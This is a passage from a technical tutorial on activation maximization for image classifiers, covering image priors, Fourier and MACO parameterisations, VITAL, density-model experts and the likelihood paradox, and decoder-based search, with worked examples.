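where c is the colour channel, i and j give the pixel's position, and the sum runs over all three. For a single row of pixels, this reduces to the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours. The rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same L2 penalty, but their total variations are 3 and 1. Total variation therefore discourages the fast alternation typical of fooling images. A gradual rise from 0 to 1 also has a total variation of 1, so in one dimension the penalty does not favour a blurred edge over a sharp one.

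Blurring the image slightly at each step also removes fine noise, but it weakens real edges too. A bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their values are similar, preserves edges better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes blurring the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can then still build up if the gradient supports it consistently over many steps. Researchers often combine several such priors, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) reports that doing so produces clearer images.

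Random transformations constrain the image indirectly. Before each step, the program applies a small random shift, rotation or rescaling τ to the image, so the search maximises the average of s(τ(x)) instead of s(x). A pattern of alternating light and dark pixels may raise the score at one exact position, but a shift of one pixel turns it into its negative. Its contribution largely cancels when averaged over many shifts, while a broad curve or patch of colour survives. This prior removes features that depend on exact alignment, including some that the network does respond to.

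Patch priors make small regions resemble pieces of real photographs. Some researchers match the colour statistics of patches to those in a dataset, and others penalise the distance from each patch to its nearest neighbours in a database. A patch prior can rule out unnatural colour combinations that a penalty on single pixels would allow.

### Fourier parameterisation

Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization*, made low frequencies easier for the search to change. A Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to stripes one pixel wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives the position of its crests. The search adjusts a set of wave coefficients z, and the inverse transform turns them into an image:

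x = F⁻¹(k ⊙ z).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the fixed factors k are larger for broad waves. If X_f = k_f z_f is the coefficient of wave f in the image, one step of plain gradient ascent on z_f changes X_f by ηk_f² ∂s/∂X_f. The factor is squared because it enters once in the gradient and again when z becomes an image. A wave with a factor of 2 therefore grows four times as fast as one with a factor of 1 and the same ∂s/∂X_f.

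Every image remains reachable as long as no factor is zero, and no image is penalised. The preference for smooth images comes from the order in which the waves grow and the limited number of steps. Researchers call such a change of variables preconditioning. Olah and colleagues combined it with random transformations. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) credit the frequency-based search with reducing adversarial noise. Their method compares hidden units by how each responds to the inputs that most activate the others, which can be synthetic. Units unlike the others in their layer often detected undesired features of the training data.

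The approach worked less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes by maximising a vision transformer's logits, then averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes. The images contained far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. The team did not see this excess in the older networks LeNet and VGG, and adding more transformations did not make the method work on modern ones. They suggest that boosting the broad waves no longer works in very deep networks, but their measurement does not establish what causes the excess.

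### Fixed magnitude and optimised phase

Fel and colleagues' own method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the strength of every wave in advance and searches only over the phases. They chose this split because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the Fourier magnitudes of a large set of natural photographs, such as ImageNet, and average them to get r. This is necessary only once.
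2. Choose a starting phase φ for each wave.
3. Build the image x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).
4. Cut a random crop from the image, covering about 25% of it on average, resize the crop, and add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel.
5. Run the result through the network and use backpropagation to update the phases, leaving r unchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 256 steps in the published experiments, and build the final image from the last phases.

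By Parseval's theorem, the squared norm of an image is proportional to the sum of its squared Fourier magnitudes. Fixing the magnitudes therefore fixes the norm, so MACO needs no λ. Erhan and colleagues' fixed-norm search limited the total energy of the input, while MACO fixes the energy at each frequency.

The program can also average the pixel gradients over all the steps to find which regions the search changed most. Fel and colleagues use this average as a transparency map that fades out the rest of the image. The map makes the picture easier to read without affecting the search.

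The MACO paper compares MACO with the Fourier parameterisation on 500 ImageNet classes and three networks. It also reports how often six other classifiers gave the images their intended labels. For images made from a ResNetV2, the six accuracies ranged from 82% to 97% with MACO and from 20% to 64% with the Fourier parameterisation. For a vision transformer, they ranged from 48% to 84% with MACO and from 25% to 62% with the Fourier parameterisation. The gain was much smaller on FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images (lower is better). On the ResNetV2, MACO lowered it only from 318 to 313.

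The prior made the images' statistics look more natural but kept the search away from the inputs that activated the network most. On the transformer FlexiViT, MACO images reached an average logit of about 5. Removing the random crops and the noise raised the logit to 11.7 but worsened the FID from 208 to 325.

Later researchers have compared MACO with diffusion sampling and tested Fourier-based images on people. MACO's constraint gives every prototype the same Fourier magnitudes, whether the class is "zebra" or "lakeside", so the method cannot reproduce an unnatural amount of fine texture even if a network relies on it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image outside the natural spectrum. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) nonetheless presents MACO as the first method to produce feature visualizations for large modern networks without a parametric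 image model.

### Why fragments repeat

A prototype for "bell pepper" made with these priors often shows several scattered pieces of shiny green skin instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues explain in their survey that the priors mainly match the local statistics of natural images. Total variation compares adjacent pixels, blurring mixes small neighbourhoods, and a patch prior constrains only the pixels within each patch. Shifting or rotating an image does not change the number of fragments in it. Fixed Fourier magnitudes do constrain the whole image, and they rule out a perfectly regular tiling, which would concentrate the energy in a few waves, but they still allow irregularly placed copies.

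The copies often raise the target score because many classifiers average each channel over all positions before computing the logits. If a channel detects pepper skin on a 7 × 7 grid, filling one position gives 1/49 of the average that filling all 49 would give. Adding another fragment is also easier than assembling a whole object, which requires coordinated changes to distant pixels. MACO's random crops may strengthen the effect, since a crop covering a quarter of the image scores well only if it contains evidence for the class.

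Researchers have tried to produce coherent objects by favouring changes near the centre of the image, enlarging the image gradually during the search, and starting from an average of real training images. According to the survey, these measures helped somewhat but added settings to tune, and the images were still far from realistic. Starting from an average image also supplies some of the object's shape, much as a penalty centred on the class mean does.

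### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses the repetition by changing the objective. Its method looks for an image whose hidden activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than for the strongest response. The references are random photographs from the class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most.

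For each channel, the program sorts the activations across all positions in the synthetic image, does the same for each reference image, and averages the sorted reference lists. It then sets the highest averaged value as the target for the position with the highest synthetic activation, the second-highest value as the target for the position with the second-highest activation, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations and their targets, summed over the chosen layers.

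Suppose a pepper-skin channel has activations of 5, 4, 6 and 1 at four positions, and the sorted reference values are 6, 1, 1 and 0. The targets are then 1, 1, 6 and 0. The search keeps the strongest fragment in place and suppresses the others, so the loss removes surplus copies without prescribing where the object should be. Görgün and colleagues keep total variation and the L2 penalty as auxiliary terms to reduce noise.

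For hidden units, they first multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. The scores are computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. A unit that detects birds' beaks may respond to photographs full of grass, and matching the raw activations would then produce grass in the image as well. Weighting by relevance reduces this effect.

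Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five ImageNet networks. They compared it with the Fourier parameterisation, MACO and DeepInversion, which optimises the class output while also matching feature statistics. They asked both the original network and CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, to identify the class. For ResNet-50, the results were as follows:

| Method | Correct according to ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP | FID |
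|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterisation | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

For the vision transformer ViT-L-32, CLIP recognised 56.0% of the VITAL images and 17.5% of the MACO images. VITAL took about 40 seconds per image, and MACO took 23 to 28 seconds.

The CLIP results are the most informative, because CLIP was not used to make the images. FID favours VITAL by design, since both compare the features of synthetic and real images. The low scores for MACO contrast with Fel and colleagues' experiment, in which other classifiers recognised most of the images made from a ResNetV2. The two experiments used different networks and resolutions. Fel and colleagues made images of 512 × 512 pixels, while the comparison with VITAL used MACO at 224 × 224. Results for hand-designed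 priors evidently depend heavily on such settings.

In a study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference patches, and described images in their own words. The median similarity between the descriptions and the true class names was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This shows that people could recognise the classes, but the study did not ask them to predict what the network would do.

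VITAL's realism also makes its images less faithful to the classifier. Without relevance scores, the loss for a class image does not include the class output or its weights. The references are photographs chosen by their labels, so if lawn mowers usually stand on grass, the generated image will tend to include grass even if the classifier's final layer ignores it. Such an image shows how the network's features represent members of the class, but not which features the classifier uses to recognise them.

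### Hand-designed priors on SAE features

The same priors work on targets that are not individual units. *SALVE* trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the 512 channel averages that feed the final layer of ResNet-18, a network fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. To visualise a feature φ, it maximises

φ(x) − λ₁||x||² − λ₂TV(x).

At each step, the program adds a 16-pixel grey border, shifts the image by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it at random, and crops it back to 224 × 224 pixels. For the feature most strongly associated with golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the initial noise and then took on a golf ball's surface texture. This sparse autoencoder has a linear encoder, so its features have no inactive region where the gradient vanishes.

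*SALVE* also edited the network's final weights to test what features do. Suppressing the dominant feature for "church" reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and barely affected the other classes. Another feature responded to tower-like shapes in both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, probably because the network could still recognise churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. These edits are stronger evidence than the images, because a synthetic picture of a tower could not have revealed this difference. The experiments used small datasets, and classes shared more features on the more varied CIFAR-100.

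The choice of target can matter as much as the prior. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* used MACO to maximise the six neurons or SAE features that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the classifier gave the resulting image the same label. For a vision transformer, the labels matched 11% of the time with neurons and 99% with SAE features, compared with 92% and 83% for ResNet-50. One likely reason for the transformer's improvement is that its neurons mix several concepts, which the SAE separates. A fooling image could also pass this check, which tests only the classifier's response.

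## A learned density model in place of the penalty

The L2 penalty cannot tell a photograph from a shuffled copy of its pixels. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace it with the log-density of an expert, a model p(x) learned from data that can make such distinctions. The search maximises

log p(ω_c|x) + log p(x).

Each step now adds two gradients. The classifier supplies ∇log p(ω_c|x), which points towards a stronger class response, and the expert supplies its score function ∇log p(x), which points towards more probable inputs.

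### What the objective measures

Bayes' rule gives the density of inputs within a class as p(x|ω_c) = p(ω_c|x)p(x)/p(ω_c). Taking logarithms,

log p(x|ω_c) = log p(ω_c|x) + log p(x) − log p(ω_c).

The last term is the logarithm of the class's overall frequency. It does not depend on x, so it has no effect on the search. Maximising the objective therefore means finding the most probable input of the class.

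The input with the highest product of density and class probability need not be the one with the highest class probability. Suppose one image of a 3 has a density of 0.02 and a class probability of 0.6, while another has a density of 0.001 and a class probability of 0.999. The products are 0.012 and about 0.001, so the first image scores higher in the search despite its lower class probability.

The identity holds only if the classifier's probabilities and the expert both fit the same data distribution. Let q(ω_c|x) be the classifier's actual output and r(x) the expert's actual density, and keep p for the true distribution. The search then maximises

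log q(ω_c|x) + log r(x) = log p(x|ω_c) + log p(ω_c) + log[q(ω_c|x)/p(ω_c|x)] + log[r(x)/p(x)].

The last two terms are the errors of the classifier and the expert. Both are zero if the models are exact. Otherwise, the search favours inputs where either model's value is too high, and good accuracy on ordinary test images does not rule out large errors elsewhere. If the expert was trained on a different collection of images, its error term also includes the difference between the two collections. The identity also fails if the target is a logit, because a logit is not a log-probability.

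Someone checking a classifier needs to see its error term, which shows where the classifier is wrong, and the expert's error term only makes those mistakes harder to see.

### The Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine

Montavon and colleagues suggest a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) as the expert. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017), in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, describe an RBM as a model with two layers, one of visible units and one of binary hidden units, with connections only between the layers. In the Gaussian version the visible units hold real numbers, such as pixel values. Its log-density is

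log p(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) − λ||x||² + constant, where f_j(x) = log(1 + exp(v_j·x + b_j)).

The vector v_j holds the weights between hidden unit j and the pixels, and b_j is a bias. Training sets both. The RBM keeps the L2 penalty and adds one learned factor f_j for each hidden unit.

A hidden unit contributes exp(0) = 1 to the density when it is off and exp(v_j·x + b_j) when it is on, and f_j is the logarithm of the sum of these two terms. If v_j·x + b_j is −4, f_j is 0.02, and if it is 4, f_j is 4.02. The factor therefore raises the density of inputs that contain its pattern v_j and has almost no effect on inputs that do not. For handwritten digits, the pattern might be a stroke.

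The gradient of f_j is σ(v_j·x + b_j)v_j, where σ is the logistic function. Each factor adds a copy of its own pattern, scaled by how strongly the pattern is already present. The combined update is

x ← x + η[∇log p(ω_c|x) + Σ_j σ(v_j·x + b_j)v_j − 2λx].

Consider one step for a classifier with two inputs, p(ω_c|x) = σ(x₁ − x₂), and an RBM with a single factor, v = (1, 1) and b = 0, and λ = ½. At x = (0.5, 0), the three gradients are:

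- classifier: (0.38, −0.38)
- learned factor: (0.62, 0.62)
- L2 term: (−0.50, 0)

They add up to about (0.50, 0.24), so a step with η = 0.1 moves the input to (0.55, 0.02). Without the factor, the sum would be (−0.12, −0.38), and the second input would fall. With the factor it rises, because the factor represents the two inputs' tendency to rise together.

This small RBM is a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on (0, 0) and the other on (1, 1). Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of Gaussians, so an RBM with 100 hidden units is a mixture of 2¹⁰⁰ Gaussians, with centres built from only 100 patterns. An RBM is therefore far more flexible than the plain penalty, but Montavon and colleagues still recommend more complex models for natural images, such as convolutional Boltzmann machines or pixel-by-pixel recurrent networks.

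### Other density models and their gradients

Any model can serve as the expert if the search can compute the gradient of its log-density with respect to the input. The main families of models differ in how they define the density and in how much computation each gradient takes.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. Its log-density is the exact sum

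log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

A convolutional version computes all the terms in one forward pass, and one backward pass then gives the gradient. A recurrent version must process the pixels in order, which is slow for large images. Some versions treat each pixel value as one of 256 categories. Their density is undefined between those values, so gradient ascent needs a smooth approximation.

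A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an image to a vector z = f(x) with a simple distribution p₀, usually a standard Gaussian. Its log-density is

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log|det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f expands or shrinks the volume around x. For example, if f doubles a single number, it spreads the data over twice the length, so the density at x is twice the density at z. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, J has 3,072 rows and columns, and a general determinant takes on the order of 3,072³, or 29 billion, operations. Flows avoid this computation with layers that copy half of the input and use it to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. The drawback is a restricted architecture, in which z must have as many entries as the image.

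An energy-based model, such as the RBM, defines p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where a network computes the energy E(x) and the constant Z makes the density integrate to one. Z does not depend on x, so the score function is −∇E(x), which one backward pass computes. Training is harder because Z depends on the model's weights, and researchers can only approximate its effect.

Diffusion models, which turn noise into images in many small steps, can also supply a density. According to *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024), the usual calculation follows an equation through all the noise levels, needs second derivatives, and takes roughly twice as much computation as evaluating the score function. Differentiating the result would take still more. Later methods use a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, to estimate the score function without computing the density.

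### The two-input classifier with an expert

The two-input classifier has weights w = (1, −1), and its inputs x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4. A Gaussian expert fitted to this data has the covariance matrix Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 4]], and its log-density is

log p(x) = −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant, with Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 1.25]].

With the raw score as the target, the gradient of the objective is w − Σ⁻¹x. It is zero at

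x* = Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

The L2 penalty with λ = ½ gave (1, −1). The expert removes the −1 and leaves the true direction of the signal. Rewriting the objective in terms of the signal and distractor shows why:

w·x − ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x = s − ½s² − d²/8.

The distractor lowers the expert's log-density without raising the score, so its best value is d = 0. The best value for the signal is s = 1. Replacing the raw score with the log-probability log σ(w·x) shortens the prototype to about (0.40, 0) but keeps its direction.

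The search needs many more steps to reach this answer than it did with the L2 penalty. Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, it reaches about (0.46, −0.40) after 10 steps and (0.83, −0.15) after 100, and it takes about 370 to get within 0.01 of (1, 0). The density falls off steeply in one direction and gently in another, so a step size that suits the steep direction makes slow progress in the gentle one. A search that stops early returns a point closer to the classifier's weights, even with a perfect expert.

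The prototype (1, 0) describes the class correctly but does not show how the classifier works. The classifier needs x₂ to cancel the distractor, but someone looking at the prototype would conclude that x₂ does not matter.

The prototype of the classifier that uses x₂ is zero at x₂, but the reverse mistake is also possible, where a prototype has a large value for an input the classifier ignores. A worse classifier with weights (1, 0) ignores x₂, yet its prototype under the same expert is Σ(1, 0) = (5, 4). The second value is large because inputs with a high x₁ usually contain a large distractor, which raises x₂ as well.

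The expert also has to model the right aspect of the data. An expert that learned the variances correctly but missed the correlation would have the covariance [[5, 0], [0, 4]] and give the prototype (5, −4), only about 6° from the direction of w.

### Filters and patterns

The two prototypes correspond to a distinction that Haufe and colleagues drew in 2014 for models of brain recordings. They call a weight vector a filter, because it specifies how to combine the measurements to extract a signal, and they call the way the signal appears in the measurements a pattern. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and nobody can tell from a single weight whether it is helping to do one or the other.

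For a linear model that extracts one signal estimate ŝ = w·x, Haufe and colleagues prove that the corresponding pattern is

a = Σw / var(ŝ).

In the two-input example, the variance of ŝ is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), the same as the prototype that the Gaussian expert gives. The L2 penalty gives the filter instead.

Their second example shows that the misleading weight can be the larger one. Two classes have different means on the first channel and the same mean on the second. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier still has weights proportional to (1, 2), because the second channel helps cancel noise in the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0).

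Whether someone needs the pattern or the filter depends on the task. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know where a brain function is located before cutting, with a brain–computer interface, which only has to decode the signal accurately. The surgeon needs the pattern, and using the filter instead could lead to an operation on the wrong tissue.

Part of this carries over to deep networks. With a Gaussian expert and any differentiable target score s(x), the search comes to rest where

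x* = Σ∇s(x*).

Under the L2 penalty, a pixel with no effect on the score ends at zero, but the density model's covariance matrix spreads the gradient to correlated pixels. A prototype of "airliner" could therefore include a patch of sky that has no effect on the score, because sky usually surrounds the pixels that the network uses.

### How closely the expert should fit

Montavon and colleagues describe four cases, from no expert to an overfitted one:

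- (a) The expert is absent or very coarse, so the class probability alone determines the prototype.
- (b) The expert is slightly underfitted. It might favour natural colours, for instance, but have no information about the shapes of objects.
- (c) The expert is close to the true data distribution.
- (d) The expert is overfitted, with narrow peaks at particular examples, and it almost alone determines the prototype.

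A classifier with one input is enough to show the balance shifting. Let p(ω_c|x) = σ(2x), and let the expert be a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The search stops where the two gradients cancel:

2(1 − σ(2x)) = x/τ².

Suppose the real data have a standard deviation of 1, so τ = 1 is the correct fit. The last column of the table gives the prototype for a faulty classifier with its sign reversed, σ(−2x).

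| Expert's τ | Prototype x* | Class probability at x* | Prototype of the faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.99 | −2.24 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.74 | −0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Without an expert, x would increase without limit. With τ = 10, the prototype has a high class probability but is more than two standard deviations from the centre of the data. With τ = 0.1, the prototype barely moves from the expert's peak, and the correct and faulty classifiers have almost the same prototype. A real overfitted expert would have many such peaks, and the search would end near one of the training images, so the result would be much like that of a dataset search.

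Montavon and colleagues warn against using an overfitted expert to check a model, because it could hide the model's failures. They consider a slightly underfitted expert sufficient for that purpose. A classifier's mistakes often involve inputs that are rare in the data, and even a perfectly fitted expert gives those inputs a low density. An expert that enforces only natural colours removes the worst noise but still lets the search reach a strange object that the classifier wrongly accepts.

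When the classifier is already known to be right and the aim is to learn about the class, Montavon and colleagues instead recommend an expert as close as possible to the true distribution. For example, a biologist might train an accurate network on cell images to see what distinguishes a diseased cell. An underfitted expert could lead to an input that the network scores highly but that resembles no real cell. With an expert closer to the true distribution, the biologist would see the pattern of the disease rather than the network's filter.

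### High densities for unfamiliar images

This advice assumes that a good density model assigns high density to images like its training data and low density to others. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that deep density models often fail to do this. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the density of photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported density in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

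| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant value | 0.589 |

The flow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave the house numbers in SVHN a higher density than the photographs, and it gave blank images the highest density. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering of CIFAR-10 and SVHN with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. Averaging five separately trained flows did not help. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density than SVHN.

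When a density model is used as an expert, the size of the log-likelihood gap matters most. The gap between the CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions, and the gap between the test images and blank ones is about 8,800 bits. Raising a class probability from 0.1 to 1 adds only 3.3 bits to the objective. With such an expert, the objective would probably be highest for a nearly blank image with just enough structure to give the class a high probability.

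Researchers disagree about the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the average image. For two datasets with the same average, this approximation predicts a higher density for the one with less variance. SVHN has less variance than CIFAR-10 in every colour channel. They also found that moving all pixel values towards grey, which reduces the variance, raised the density of both datasets.

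Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this explanation by adding faint noise to the SVHN images. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but their density under Glow fell below that of CIFAR-10. This is strong evidence that variance does not explain the effect in an ordinary Glow, but weaker evidence against the original derivation, which Nalisnick and colleagues did for a restricted flow whose volume term is the same for every image.

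Lu and colleagues found that density models tend to assign higher density to simpler images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density and by how small each one's JPEG file is. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer. They then retrained some of the models on a single complex image, the one with the lowest density in the training set. Glow and iGPT still ranked the test images much as before, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. The correlation for PixelCNN++ was only 0.13, and it mostly gave higher density to images with colours and textures like those of its one training image. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why simple images get higher density.

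Another explanation concerns the data more than the networks. *Resultant* (2024), which reviews several accounts and calls the problem unresolved, describes an analysis based on entropy, a measure of how varied a dataset is. The average log-density that a model r gives to images from a distribution q is

E_q[log r(x)] = −KL(q‖r) − H(q).

KL(q‖r) measures how badly the model fits those images, and H(q) is their entropy. A CIFAR-10 model fits house numbers worse than it fits CIFAR-10 images, but it can still assign house numbers a higher average density if their entropy is low enough. This explanation is consistent with the noise experiment, because even faint noise makes smooth regions much less predictable.

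A better density model would not necessarily solve the problem, because even a perfect one can have its peak at an input that almost never occurs. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) argues that a good approximation of the true distribution would give unfamiliar data a lower likelihood. But in a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density at the origin is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample. Nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the origin, and almost none fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. A search for the highest density would still end at the origin.

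Karczewski and colleagues explored the regions near such peaks in diffusion models trained on photographs by altering the sampling procedure to favour high-density images. They obtained blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the change began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling almost never produced images of such high density. In a model of faces, images containing less information had higher estimated density, with a correlation of 97%. The experiments used no classifier, but they come closest to what the expert's term does in activation maximization because they involved searching for high-density images rather than measuring the density of existing ones.

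Methods that improve a density model's detection of unfamiliar data do not necessarily make it a better expert. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar examples, and this restores the expected ordering. The method works even when the flow receives noise instead of the image, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the stored examples. It does not change the flow's own gradient, which a search would follow.

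An expert is still useful against the most common kind of fooling image, which is high-frequency noise. Density models tend to give this noise a low value because it is complex, so the expert steers the search away from it. The expert is much less reliable against smooth, simple images that look nothing like the class, although gradient ascent may stop at a local peak before it reaches them. On MNIST, where real digits are themselves simple, Montavon and colleagues obtained sharp prototypes with an RBM.

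Even a successful prototype may lack a detail only because the density model favours simple images. If a lawn mower appears on a plain background, the classifier may ignore grass, or the density model may have removed the grass because a plain background has a higher density. One check is to paste grass behind the mower and see whether the class probability changes.

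## Searching in the code space of a decoder

Many generative models produce realistic samples without providing a density that a search could maximise. As Montavon and colleagues describe, such a model draws a code z from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and a decoder g turns the code into an input g(z). With a decoder trained on handwritten digits, most codes give an image that looks like a digit.

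Activation maximization can use the decoder in place of an expert. The search over codes then maximises

log p(ω_c|g(z)) − λ||z||².

If the search ends at the code z*, the prototype is x* = g(z*). The search can reach only images that the decoder can produce. With λ = ½, the penalty matches the log-density of a standard Gaussian code, up to a constant.

### How the gradient reaches the code

Each step of the search has four parts, and the weights of both networks stay fixed throughout:

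1. Decode the current code into an image x = g(z), and run the image through the classifier.
2. Use backpropagation to compute ∇_x log p(ω_c|x), the gradient with respect to the pixels. A search over pixels would use the same gradient.
3. Continue backpropagation through the decoder. This multiplies the pixel gradient by Jᵀ, where the matrix J contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each entry of the code.
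4. Update the code with the rule z ← z + η(Jᵀ∇_x log p(ω_c|x) − 2λz).

Suppose raising one code entry brightens three pixels at the same rate, and the classifier's gradient at those pixels is 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. The gradient for the code entry is their sum, 0.4, so the search raises the entry and brightens all three pixels, including the third, which a search over pixels would have darkened.

Ignoring the penalty, a small step in the code changes the image by about ηJJᵀ∇_x log p(ω_c|x), whereas a step in a pixel search changes it by η∇_x log p(ω_c|x). The matrix JJᵀ spreads the gradient at each pixel to all the pixels that the decoder changes along with it. This is why updates to a code are more coherent than updates to separate pixels, as Nguyen and colleagues observe in their survey.

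### Generative adversarial training

Many of the decoders come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). Training a GAN involves two networks with opposing objectives. The generator g turns random codes into images, and the discriminator D receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, give the usual objective as

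min_g max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(g(z)))].

The first average is over real images and the second over random codes. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the objective is about −0.21. If it can't distinguish them and always outputs 0.5, the objective is about −1.39. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it.

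The generator does not need to compute a density, so it is easier to build for large images than most density models. However, adversarial training is often unstable, and a generator can learn to produce only part of the variety in its training data, a failure called mode collapse.

### The two-input classifier with a decoder

In the two-input example, the inputs are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the classifier has the weights w = (1, −1). The linear decoder g(z) = Az, with

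A = [[1, 2], [0, 2]],

reproduces these data exactly from two standard Gaussian code entries. The first entry supplies the signal, and twice the second supplies the distractor.

With the raw score as the target and ½||z||² as the penalty, the search maximises w·Az − ½||z||². The gradient is Aᵀw − z, which is zero at

z* = Aᵀw = (1, 0).

Decoding this code gives x* = Az* = (1, 0), the same prototype that the Gaussian expert gave. The two match exactly because AAᵀ equals the data covariance matrix Σ, so x* = AAᵀw = Σw.

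The decoder's search is faster, though. Starting from zero with η = 0.1, it covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step and comes within 0.01 of the answer after 44 steps, compared with about 370 for the expert. Stopping early also does less harm. After 10 steps, the decoder's search is at (0.65, 0), which is already in the right direction, while the expert's was at (0.46, −0.40).

The result depends on what the decoder can produce. The table adds two decoders with a single code entry, and the worse classifier with weights (1, 0).

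| Decoder | Output | Prototype for weights (1, −1) | Prototype for weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = [[1, 2], [0, 2]] | Signal and distractor | (1, 0) | (5, 4) |
| A = (2, 2)ᵀ | Distractor only | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| A = (1, 0)ᵀ | Signal only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The decoder A = (2, 2)ᵀ produces only inputs with x₁ = x₂. The correct classifier gives all of them a score of zero, so the penalty alone determines the result and the search returns (0, 0). The classifier responds strongly to the signal, but the signal can't appear in the prototype because it is outside the decoder's range.

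The signal-only decoder instead hides a fault, because it gives both classifiers the prototype (1, 0) even though the worse one responds mostly to the distractor. Someone who saw only these prototypes would conclude that both classifiers had isolated the signal.

### Probable codes and probable inputs

The penalty favours probable codes, but Montavon and colleagues warn that a probable code may not produce a probable input. The decoder stretches some regions of the code space, lowering the density of the resulting inputs, and compresses others, raising it.

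The change-of-variables formula, which also gives a normalizing flow its density, expresses this effect. For a smooth, invertible decoder with as many code entries as inputs,

p_x(g(z)) = p_z(z) / |det J(z)|.

Suppose the code has a single entry z with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the decoder is g(z) = tanh(3z), whose output lies between −1 and 1. The expansion at z is the decoder's derivative, 3(1 − tanh²(3z)).

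| Code z | Density of the code | Expansion | Input g(z) | Density of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0.995 | 8.2 |

The code 0 has a higher density than the code 1, but the input decoded from it has a density about 60 times lower. This is because the decoder spreads the codes from −0.1 to 0.1 over inputs from −0.29 to 0.29, but compresses those from 0.9 to 1.1 into inputs from 0.991 to 0.997.

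This decoder could represent a pixel that is usually close to black or white, since about 62% of its samples lie beyond ±0.9. The penalty still pulls the code towards 0, which gives mid-grey, a value this decoder rarely produces. The linear decoder in the two-input example avoids this problem because it expands every part of the code space by the same factor.

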